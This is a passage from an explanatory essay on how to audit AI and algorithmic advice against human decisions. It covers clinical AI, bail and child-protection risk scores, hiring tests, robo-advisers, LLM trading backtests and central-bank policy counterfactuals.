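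The same physicians judged that the AI's guidance matched local guidelines in all but 14 of the 1,469 records, so it must have matched them in at least 101 of the 115 records with harmful advice. Checking advice against guidelines is easy and popular, but it evidently doesn't establish that the advice is safe.

Penda's own quality team had checked 99 outputs from that version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% were harmful, the chance of finding none among 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The AI may have changed between the two reviews, but more likely the reviewers had different standards. An audit that relies on expert opinion should therefore publish its definition of harm and, ideally, have outsiders apply it.

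### AI and doctors in virtual urgent care

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), a well-known American study, also relies only on expert ratings. It covers 461 video visits to an urgent care service run with the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai. Before each visit, an AI from K Health asked the patient about 25 questions, read the medical record and suggested a diagnosis, tests, drugs and referrals. A doctor then saw the patient and made the decisions.

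The two agreed on everything in 262 visits (56.8%). Experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and 85 randomly chosen agreements, and weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

| Rating | AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor's higher in 11.3%. The AI's advantage was largest for urinary symptoms, at 40.8% to 9.2%. Doctors often treated these patients without ordering the urine tests that guidelines call for. The gap was much smaller for coughs, sore throats and other respiratory symptoms, at 15.9% to 11.7%.

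The doctors did better when a patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the video call, or when they could see something the AI could not, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. They also avoided sending young, healthy patients with COVID-19 to the emergency department unnecessarily. The AI and the doctor both made optimal decisions in 58.3% of visits, and at least one of them did in about 86%. Always picking the better of the two decisions would therefore give better results than following either one alone, but the study doesn't show that doctors can do this.

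The study compares the AI alone with doctors who may not have seen its advice. They had to scroll down to find it, and nobody recorded whether they did. In each of the 199 disagreements, the doctor may have rejected the advice or never read it. The study therefore can't show whether seeing the advice helped, or whether doctors were right to reject it.

The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health paid for the study and had employees take part in the reviewing. More than half of the disagreements needed a third reviewer because the first two gave very different scores. The sample includes only visits where the AI was confident enough to give full advice. It withheld its recommendations in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records. Those visits don't lower its score, but someone would still have to handle them if a hospital let the AI decide alone.

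The researchers did not follow up the patients, so nobody knows whether the AI's optimal plans would have made them better sooner. That is a serious gap, given the results of the Penda trial. Experts in that trial also thought well of the AI's advice, and they gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who could see it, but patients' outcomes did not clearly improve.

### Advice given to the public

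The lack of a clear benefit at Penda could be due to clinicians not following the advice, but that explanation doesn't fit a British trial in which most people said they had followed it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people to match the UK population. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies.

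Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% did. A filter blocked harmful replies before anyone saw them, and the researchers judged that 0.09% of the AI's messages would have been potentially harmful without it.

The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with talking about hobbies. It lowered well-being in the short term, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. Even good advice from a single conversation may be too little to change how someone feels weeks later. The advice may still have helped some people with the problem they raised, such as finding a job, which a measure of general well-being could miss.

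The adherence figures are weak evidence that people followed the advice. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although that chatbot had not been instructed to give any. People may have counted things they would have done anyway, or wanted to please the researchers. Nobody checked what they did. Clinicians' statements about monitoring their patients proved unreliable when researchers compared them with the charts, and there is little reason to expect the public's statements to be more accurate.

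Whether people follow AI advice depends partly on its quality. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. In the British trial, giving the AI personal details about the participant raised reported adherence from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants who got this personalized advice also reported higher well-being than those who got advice without the personal details.

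Chance decided who got the personalised version, but this doesn't show that following the advice made them happier, because personal details could improve well-being in other ways, such as by making the advice more suitable or the conversation more pleasant. The complier formula would attribute the whole difference to the extra 4.1% of people who followed the advice. To measure the effect of following personal advice, researchers would need to change how many people follow it without changing the advice itself, for example by sending a random half of them a reminder a few days later.

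## What audits of courts, child protection and hiring have found

Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release far more people than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) uses this to estimate what would have happened if bail judges in a large US city had followed an algorithm instead of overriding it. It concludes that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done and 10% did better.

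NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining the roughly 16% with the highest score for new crime. Judges saw the scores and the recommendation before deciding. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Overall, 83% of defendants went free before trial.

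### Holding strictness constant

A judge who releases almost everyone will usually release more people who go on to miss court or commit a crime. That may reflect a preference for leniency, not poor judgement of risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with an equally strict version of the algorithm:

Effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

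The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested for a new crime before their case ends.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 13% of those commit misconduct. An equally strict algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Judges detained some of those people, so selective labels hide how they would have behaved. But chance decides which judge a defendant gets, so the low-scoring defendants are alike, on average, from one judge to the next. These invented figures cover only the low-scoring group:

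| Judge | Low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 8% |
| Lenient | 90% | 9% |
| Imaginary judge who releases them all | 100% | 10% (extrapolated) |

A line through the real judges' results reaches a misconduct rate of 10% at full release, so the algorithm's rate would be 10%. This judge's overrides raised the rate by 3 percentage points.

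Angelova and colleagues repeated the extrapolation at cut-offs covering every judge's release rate. The estimate for any one judge is noisy, so they then corrected for chance when estimating the shares of judges who did better and worse than the algorithm.

In Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15%. For an estimated 69% of judges, the misconduct rate was higher than if they had released the same number of people at random. The published article's abstract repeats the finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better, and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

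### Testing the result

The method needs some judges who release nearly everyone, because otherwise it has to extrapolate too far. Some judges in this city released over 95% of their defendants. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and used bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Bounds that ignored the random assignment of cases to judges would have ranged from 0% to 98%.

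The comparison with random release is less reliable. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimate for releasing everyone is 14.7%. Together with the 83% release rate, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. If they had behaved like released defendants with the same recommendation, the figure would be about 20%. The judges may have detained the safer people, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the rate for detained defendants could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The 69% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 97%.

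The study also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city required this, but a judge might care more about violent crime than about missed hearings. The results were similar for missed hearings, new crimes and violent crimes taken separately. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to do better on racial fairness, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

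A more serious objection is that judges also set conditions for release. They can order supervision or drug treatment, which might prevent misconduct among the people they release. They can require money bail, and the study counts defendants who couldn't pay as detained, so who goes free depends partly on who has money. Some of the gap between judges and the algorithm may therefore come from these conditions rather than from how well judges predict risk.

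### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm, so they formed a "high-skill" group of judges with more than a 10% chance of beating it. This group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the other judges' was 3.5 points higher. Judges' results in the first half of the period helped predict their results in the second, so the differences were not just luck.

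The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which another person had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not fall.

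In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less on demographic factors such as race. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. This is consistent with the idea that they understood defendants better, but also with the objection that supervision and treatment accounted for some of their better results.

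### Why the Dane County trial reached the opposite verdict

In Dane County, the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. Part of the explanation is that the two studies tested different tools and treated strictness differently. In cases the judge decided without advice, Dane County's tool recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge set it 25.2% of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated those recommendations as they stood, so the tool's harshness counted against it. Angelova and colleagues replaced their tool's actual cut-off with one that matched each judge's release rate. A tool that ranks people well but recommends bail too often could therefore do worse than judges under the first method but better under the second.

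The treatment of errors differs too. Ben-Michael and colleagues' verdict can depend on ℓ, the weight given to unnecessary bail. At equal release rates, the weight can't change the verdict. Every extra offender a judge releases takes the place of a harmless person, whom the judge detains instead, so false negatives and false positives rise together:

Difference in weighted error = (1 + ℓ) × difference in false negatives

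Misconduct is 2.4 points higher among the 83% of defendants released, which means about two more false negatives per 100 defendants. Because the release rate is held fixed, there are also about two more false positives. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic city therefore does worse than the algorithm whatever the value of ℓ.

The judges' situations also differed. The clearest result from Dane County is for a judge who had not seen the advice, while every judge in the other city had seen it. Those judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out. Grimon and Mills (2025) also note in *Better Together?* that earlier research on the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge. That judge could have been as good as the best 10% elsewhere.

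The results are therefore compatible. An audit should compare people with the tool as it stands to show whether to adopt its recommendations. It should also compare them with the tool adjusted to be as strict as they are, to show whether the tool ranks cases better than people do.

### How a recommendation changes decisions

The choice of cut-off also matters because people respond to a recommendation as well as to the prediction behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky that nearly separated the two effects. Before June 2011, court officers could tell judges whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, but the formula for the ratings stayed the same.

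Albright examined about 131,000 cases. On the algorithm's scale of 0 to 24, a score of 13 was moderate and 14 was high, so defendants just on either side of that line had almost the same predicted risk. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". The difference between the gaps, 6.2 points, is the estimated effect of the recommendation. Of defendants with a score of 14, 16% avoided money bail, so the estimated effect is an increase of almost 40%.

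The main difficulty is that the law also made the ratings a compulsory part of the conversation, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they were hearing the rating for the first time. To check, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 9.9 points after the law, only 2.0 more than before, which suggests that judges already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. Even if the whole 6.5-point gap at the higher cutoff came from the rating, correcting for this would leave an effect of about 4.6 points, or roughly 30%. Albright therefore puts the increase at 30% to 40% for these borderline cases.

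Albright's explanation, which fits McLaughlin and Spiess' model, is that judges face less blame for a release that goes wrong if they followed a recommendation. But the Kentucky recommendation came from the state legislature, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. They may have been deferring to lawmakers or avoiding the trouble of giving a reason. Advice from a company's software might have less influence.

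The recommendation also reflected a policy choice. It covered 90% of cases, although only 32% of defendants had been avoiding money bail. Lawmakers would have had to set the cut-off at 4 instead of 14 to match judges' existing practice. A ledger should therefore record the prediction and the cut-off separately. Otherwise, an auditor could mistake a change in policy for the effect of better information.

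The same recommendation can also affect groups differently. In a 2024 draft, Albright found that it widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation.

### Wrong scores in child protection

Child protection agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. Staff at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to pursue. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether people notice when an algorithm is mistaken.

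The researchers could compare the score staff saw with the score the model should have given. Staff changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This is better evidence of useful overrides than an override rate, because the researchers knew which scores were wrong.

The study shows that people can protect a system from a bad input, which is easier than improving on a correctly calculated score. It doesn't show that staff recognised the errors as errors, because they could read the family's records themselves, and a faulty score would tend to disagree with those records. The corrected score was also not necessarily right about the child.

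### A trial with children's hospital records

Grimon and Mills also measured what happened to the children. Their trial in a Colorado county covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard.

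The researchers linked the children to hospital records from across the state. Their main measure was a "harm index", which averages six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs.

| Outcome | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions for injury | 21% lower | 0.068 |
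| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 60% lower | 0.004 |

These results are encouraging but fragile. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way to combine them, and none of the six fell significantly on its own at the usual 5% level. They had not planned the analysis of the worst 1% either. Reports of further maltreatment did not fall significantly. But all six kinds of visit became less common, and several other ways of combining them gave similar results.

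The score changed which children the teams investigated, but it didn't make them investigate more families, or more of the families with high scores. An auditor who measured the tool's influence by adherence would therefore have concluded that it had none. With the score, teams found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, up from 6%, and the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than those passed over without the score. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation.

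State law required some investigations whatever the score, so the agency couldn't test the algorithm alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated a best case for it. In this scenario, the 30% of children with the highest scores are investigated, and any other child whom the teams had investigated is assumed to be no worse off without a visit. They then tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps a child. For realistic values, teams with the score did slightly better than this best case, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates therefore don't establish the claim in their abstract that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation, though it is plausible given how far the assumptions favour the algorithm.

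Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The placements might explain some of that fall, since a child who has left home is less likely to be the subject of another report about that home. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An average effect across all scores could therefore hide a large effect on a few cases.

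### Managers who overrule a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), the best-known study of overrides in hiring, covers 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and let managers hire against its recommendations. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. If those managers had mostly been spotting talent that the test missed, their hires should have been better.

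The comparison is between managers, though, so it doesn't show that any particular override was a mistake. Managers who often overrule a test may be worse at hiring in other ways. A manager can also appear to overrule the test when the recommended applicants turned the job down. Selective labels are a problem here too, because outcomes are observed only for applicants who were hired.

### Finding the overrides worth keeping

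Overrides have the best chance of helping when people have relevant information that the tool lacks. The Colorado teams had heard the new allegation, which the score didn't include. But extra information isn't enough. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the same reports, and most seem to have used the additional details badly.

How often people override an algorithm is a poor guide to how well they decide. In the job-test study, frequent overrides were associated with worse hires, but better and weaker judges overrode their algorithm about equally often. A court that capped overrides would therefore restrict its better judges about as much as its weaker ones.

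Giving more discretion to people whose overrides work would help, but identifying them takes a lot of data. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study averaged about 610 cases each, of which about 510 ended in release. With a misconduct rate of 16%, each judge's rate has a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points either way from chance alone, which is larger than the average effect of overrides. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 6,000 cases per judge, about ten times as many.

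A ledger could provide useful answers sooner if it grouped overrides by reason instead of by person. One judge may detain only a few people because they have no telephone number, but 62 judges together will detain many. If more lenient judges release similar people and few of those released commit misconduct, the court can tell every judge to stop treating a missing telephone number as a warning sign.

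## Ledgers for investment advice and economic policy

Markets record prices whether or not any one person trades, so an investor who ignores a tip can still look up the stock's price a month later. This avoids the problem of selective labels that arises in bail decisions, where a court never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved on release. If an AI system recommended a stock at $50 and it now trades at $53, following the advice would have earned about 6%. That estimate leaves out transaction costs, and a large purchase can itself push the price up.

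### Paper portfolios and implementation shortfall

The implementation shortfall is the gap between the results of a paper portfolio, which ignores trading costs, and the real one. Leinweber prices the paper trades at the midquote, which is halfway between the best prices that buyers and sellers are offering when the investor decides to buy.

Suppose an AI advises a fund to buy 10,000 shares at $50. The fund manages to buy 8,000, at an average price of $50.30 plus 10 cents a share in commissions. A month later the stock is at $53.

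Paper gain: 10,000 × ($53 − $50) = $30,000

Real gain: 8,000 × ($53 − $50.40) = $20,800

| Source of the $9,200 shortfall | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions | 8,000 × $0.10 | $800 |
| Price rise while the fund was buying | 8,000 × $0.30 | $2,400 |
| Shares the fund never bought | 2,000 × $3 | $6,000 |

Most of the shortfall comes from the missing shares. If the stock had fallen to $48 instead, not owning those shares would have saved the fund $4,000, and the real portfolio would have lost $800 less than the paper one.

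The fund's own buying may have caused only part of the 30-cent rise. If good news would have raised the price by 20 cents anyway, the fund's buying cost it 10 cents a share, or $800. Leinweber points out that nobody can measure this cost exactly, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the trade. Finance therefore has a missing counterfactual too, although it hardly matters to someone buying a few shares in a large company.

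A ledger that uses real prices for the tips an investor followed and paper prices for the rest will make the ignored tips look too good. The analyst should deduct a realistic trading cost from the return on each ignored tip, and a single rate may not be accurate enough. Leinweber examined 13,651 purchases by a large US corporate pension fund in 1991. Small trades, which people expected to be cheap, accounted for a disproportionate share of the costs. Large ones cost less than expected, apparently because traders gave them more attention.

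### Shortfalls in practice

The investment newsletter Value Line is a famous example of a shortfall. From 1979 to 1991, a paper portfolio of its recommendations returned 26.2% a year, while Value Line's own fund returned 16.1%. Over 12 years, those rates would turn $10,000 into about $163,000 and $60,000, respectively. The fund followed the newsletter's recommendations, but waited briefly after publication to avoid trading ahead of subscribers. Leinweber attributes the gap to the cost of implementation. Subscribers' buying may have raised prices before the fund could trade, and the fund's fees may explain some of the gap.

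Published tips can move prices. Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The "Dartboard" Column*, studied stocks that analysts recommended in a monthly Wall Street Journal feature. Over the two days after publication, these stocks returned an average of 4% more than expected, on about twice the normal trading volume. Part of the gain disappeared within 25 trading days. They conclude that the analysts provided some real information, but that naive buying also pushed up the price.

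This is outcome performativity, and it can make a tip look profitable when its readers lost money. For example, a stock might trade at $100 before publication, $104 two days later and $102 after five weeks. A paper portfolio that starts at $100 shows a 2% gain, but a reader who bought at $104 has lost about 2%. The ledger should use a price the user could have got after receiving the advice.

Trading costs also depend on who is trading, so a ledger should use the costs of the investor who received the advice, not an industry average. *What You See is Not What You Get* (Patton and Weller, 2018) compared the paper returns of well-known strategies with what 4,267 US mutual funds earned from them between 1970 and 2016. For momentum, which means buying recent winners and betting against recent losers, the funds' returns fell short by at least 7.2% to 7.6% a year, enough to wipe out most of the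 profit. About half of that shortfall arose because the funds had trouble betting against stocks. For buying cheap, out-of-favour stocks, the shortfall was 2.6% to 4.1%. But an earlier study of one large investment manager, which the paper cites, found that momentum remained profitable after costs.

### Advice to savers and insurance customers

Market prices make it fairly easy to estimate what following an AI's advice would have earned. They don't show what investors would have done without the advice, so comparing people's results with and without AI is as hard in finance as elsewhere.

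In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied software that builds a portfolio to suit each investor's holdings and preferences. People who had owned few stocks ended up with more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. In a 2018 draft, D'Acunto and colleagues found these gains among people who had owned fewer than five stocks. The software also reduced, but did not eliminate, habits such as chasing trends.

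Users of the software had more money than other investors, traded more and already earned better returns for the risk they took. An (2018), in *Discussion on "The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising"*, notes that the effects were estimated by comparing users before and after they adopted the software. Someone who signs up for advice may have just decided to take more care with money, and might have bought a wider range of stocks without it.

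A randomised trial avoids this problem. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, randomly assigned 1,185 older Californians to one of three websites while choosing prescription drug insurance for 2017. The first site linked to public resources. The second showed each plan's official quality rating and its likely cost, based on the person's prescriptions. The third also gave an algorithm's score for each plan and highlighted the top three.

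In the group with the basic site, 28% switched plans. Showing people costs and ratings raised this by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, but adding the scores raised it by 8 points. The people offered the scores also chose plans that cut their expected costs by $94 more than the basic group's choices did. Only 81% of them used the tool, so the complier effect was $94 ÷ 0.81, or about $116.

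Bundorf and colleagues could calculate what a plan would have cost someone who didn't choose it by applying its prices and coverage rules to the person's list of drugs. This is almost as convenient as using a stock price, but it misses any drug that a doctor prescribed later. It also treats a cheaper plan as a better one. The algorithm's developers chose how to combine cost and quality in its score, and the researchers worry that such scores may change what people want from a plan as well as what they know about it.

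Adherence would have been a poor measure of the scores' influence. Whether or not the site showed the scores, the share of people who chose one of the top three plans was 5 to 6 percentage points higher than in the basic group, and neither increase was statistically significant. Records of only the people who signed up would also have been misleading, because those whose choices the advice would probably have changed most were the least likely to sign up.

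### Why backtests flatter language models

A backtest runs an adviser on old data to see how its advice would have turned out. Language models are hard to test this way because their training data may include what happened next. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) points out that a model trained in 2024 may already contain information about how stocks moved from 2018 to 2020. If it picks a winner from those years, the backtest can't show whether the model analysed the company or remembered the result.

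Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna's memory by asking it how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without supplying any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its guesses and the real movements was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

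This kind of memory can inflate returns considerably. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading systems built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The market rose by about 13.8% in the 2021 test period and 13.4% in the 2024 one, but the systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024. The two periods may have differed in other ways, so memory need not explain the whole drop. But the team also altered the inputs, for example by deleting earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones, and 69% to 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same. More of them should have changed if the systems were analysing their inputs.

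*DatedGPT* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using models whose training data stops at a chosen year. Using the newest version for every year of a backtest, instead of the version trained only on earlier data, raised one model's Sharpe ratio (return relative to how much it varies) from 3.20 to 3.65. That increase is much smaller than the drop in *Profit Mirage*, so the size of the problem seems to depend on the model and the task.

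Even a simple trading rule can look profitable if the test uses information that wasn't available at the time of the trade. Wang tested a rule that bought stocks after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule made an average profit of 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so nobody could have acted on them at that day's closing price. When Wang used the time of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

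A ledger of a language model's advice can therefore include older cases only if the model's training data ends before those cases began and the model can't look up what happened.

### Language models in live markets

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes an AI system that kept most of such a record for 102 trading days in 2026. The system managed a $100,000 paper account and logged every decision before the result existed. From the fifth day on, it also stored the full text sent to the model so that researchers could rerun those decisions. The model calls cost $455. The paper trades used live prices, but they couldn't show how real orders would have moved those prices.

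Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, went on to trade with real money. They gave accounts to four methods that had done well in paper trading, including one language model, Qwen. Here are Qwen's results from 24 August to 21 September 2026:

| Test | Return |
|---|---|
| Backtest | 6.18% |
| Paper trading | 10.10% |
| Real money | 3.72% |
| Buying and holding Bitcoin | 11.63% |

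The other three methods lost money. Yu and colleagues found that the difference between intended and actual prices was nearly six times as large with real money as on paper, which may explain some of Qwen's shortfall. Chance may explain some of it too, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Four weeks of trading is also too short to show much about skill.

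A good return may not come from the model. In *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026), a paper account gained 34.5% in under six months, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The account also fell by as much as 26.8% from its peak, compared with at most 6.3% for the fund. But it had been following fixed fallback rules, not the language model. The ledger therefore needs to record which part of a system produced each trade.

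Investors call the part of a return that comes from exposure to the market "beta" and the rest "alpha". Wang ran six small and mid-size models through markets from 2020, 2022 and 2026, in 91 runs. None had a statistically significant alpha. In 2022, the models' average returns ranged from −8.4% to 1.4%, while the index fund lost 18.6%, but the models kept only about 44% of their money in stocks that year. Someone who put 44% in the index fund and left the rest in cash would have lost about 8%.

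Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random stock from the same industry on the same day. The models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would indicate no skill. Few other fields allow this test. A hospital, for example, has no record of how a patient would have done on a random alternative drug. Stronger models than those in the study were available and may pick stocks better, but *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a test in live markets, found that models' scores on ordinary tests poorly predicted how well they traded.

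Detecting skill from returns alone takes a very long time. In a typical run, about a year of trading gave an alpha with a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. With that much noise, an adviser who truly beat the market by 2 points a year would need about 100 years of returns for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Scoring individual decisions is quicker. Across 9,101 trades, the models' choices trailed the index fund by an average of 0.10% over the next five days, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30% behind to 0.09% ahead.

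### One economy and no second copy

If a central bank rejects an AI's advice to raise interest rates, nobody can look up what the rise would have done. The bank also makes only a few such decisions a year, and each one affects the conditions for the next.

An analyst could try to fill the gap by using past data to estimate how inflation responds to interest rates. The classic objection is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. It holds that relationships in economic data change when policy changes, as *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) explains. Suppose a central bank has always reacted weakly to inflation, so firms expect inflation to last and raise their prices in advance. If the bank adopted an AI's advice to react strongly every time, firms would expect lower inflation and raise their prices less. Estimates from the years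 when the bank reacted weakly would miss this effect.

Some central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, publish comparisons between their interest rates and those that simple rules would prescribe. The best-known rule, which John Taylor proposed in 1993, is

Interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

where the output gap is how far the economy is running above its sustainable level, in per cent. With inflation at 4% and an output gap of 1%, the rule prescribes 7.5%. If the actual rate is 5%, the bank is 2.5 points below the rule.

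Like an agreement rate, this comparison shows how far the bank departed from the advice but not whether departing was a mistake. It also takes today's inflation as given. If the bank had followed the rule for the past two years, inflation might now be 3%, and the rule would prescribe only 6%. The comparison is still useful because it gives the public a fixed standard and presses the bank to explain its departures.

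### Building a counterfactual from surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show how to estimate what would have happened under a different policy rule. They use policy shocks, in which a central bank surprised people by departing from its usual behaviour. Some shocks change interest rates immediately, while others are news about future rates. Researchers who know the effects of enough different shocks can combine them to imitate a new rule.

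In this invented example, rising oil prices push up inflation. The central bank normally raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, but an AI had advised raising it by 2. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| | Inflation this year | Inflation next year | Rate this year | Rate next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the usual rule | +3 | +2 | +4.5 | +3 |
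| Effect of a surprise 1-point rise now | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Effect of announcing now a 1-point rise for next year | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Oil shock plus half of each policy shock | +2.5 | +1.75 | +5 | +3.5 |

In the bottom row, the interest rate rises by twice as much as inflation in both years, as the AI advised. By this estimate, following the advice would therefore lower inflation by half a point this year and a quarter of a point next year. The estimate doesn't show whether that would be worth any loss of jobs or output.

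An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, would use a new surprise each year. In the example, it would raise the rate by an extra 0.75 points this year and 0.5 next year. Firms wouldn't know that another rise was coming, so the oil shock would raise this year's inflation by 2.625 points instead of 2.5. McKay and Wolf avoid this error by introducing all the shocks at the start, so that people's expectations match the new rule too.

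Their method depends on two main assumptions. First, people must respond only to the current and expected path of interest rates, not to why the bank chose it. This fails if, for example, firms take a rate rise as a sign that the bank knows something bad about the economy. Second, effects must be proportional, so that a 2-point rise has twice the effect of a 1-point rise, and a given rise has the same effect in a boom as in a recession. McKay and Wolf say the method is therefore less suitable for a lasting change such as a new inflation target. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes its own related result as "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique".

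The method also needs a separate kind of shock for each period it covers, and researchers have good estimates for only a few. McKay and Wolf used two, one with a fairly brief effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual effect, and looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule. For one kind of economic shock, they could closely imitate several rules, including a Taylor-type rule, but not a rule that held the interest rate fixed.

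A ledger should therefore record whether the AI recommended a lasting rule or a one-time change. "Raise rates by half a point today" could be either, and people would respond differently to each.

### What a policy ledger can still record

Even if nobody can estimate the effect of following the advice, a ledger can preserve what the AI recommended and test some of its forecasts. Here is an invented entry:

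| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Raise the interest rate by 0.5 points on 6 May, as a single change |
| Goal | Inflation near 2%, with a point of excess inflation as bad as a point of unemployment |
| Data | Official figures as they stood on 5 May |
| Forecast for next May if followed | Inflation 2.4%, unemployment 5.1% |
| Forecast for next May if not | Inflation 3.1%, unemployment 4.6% |
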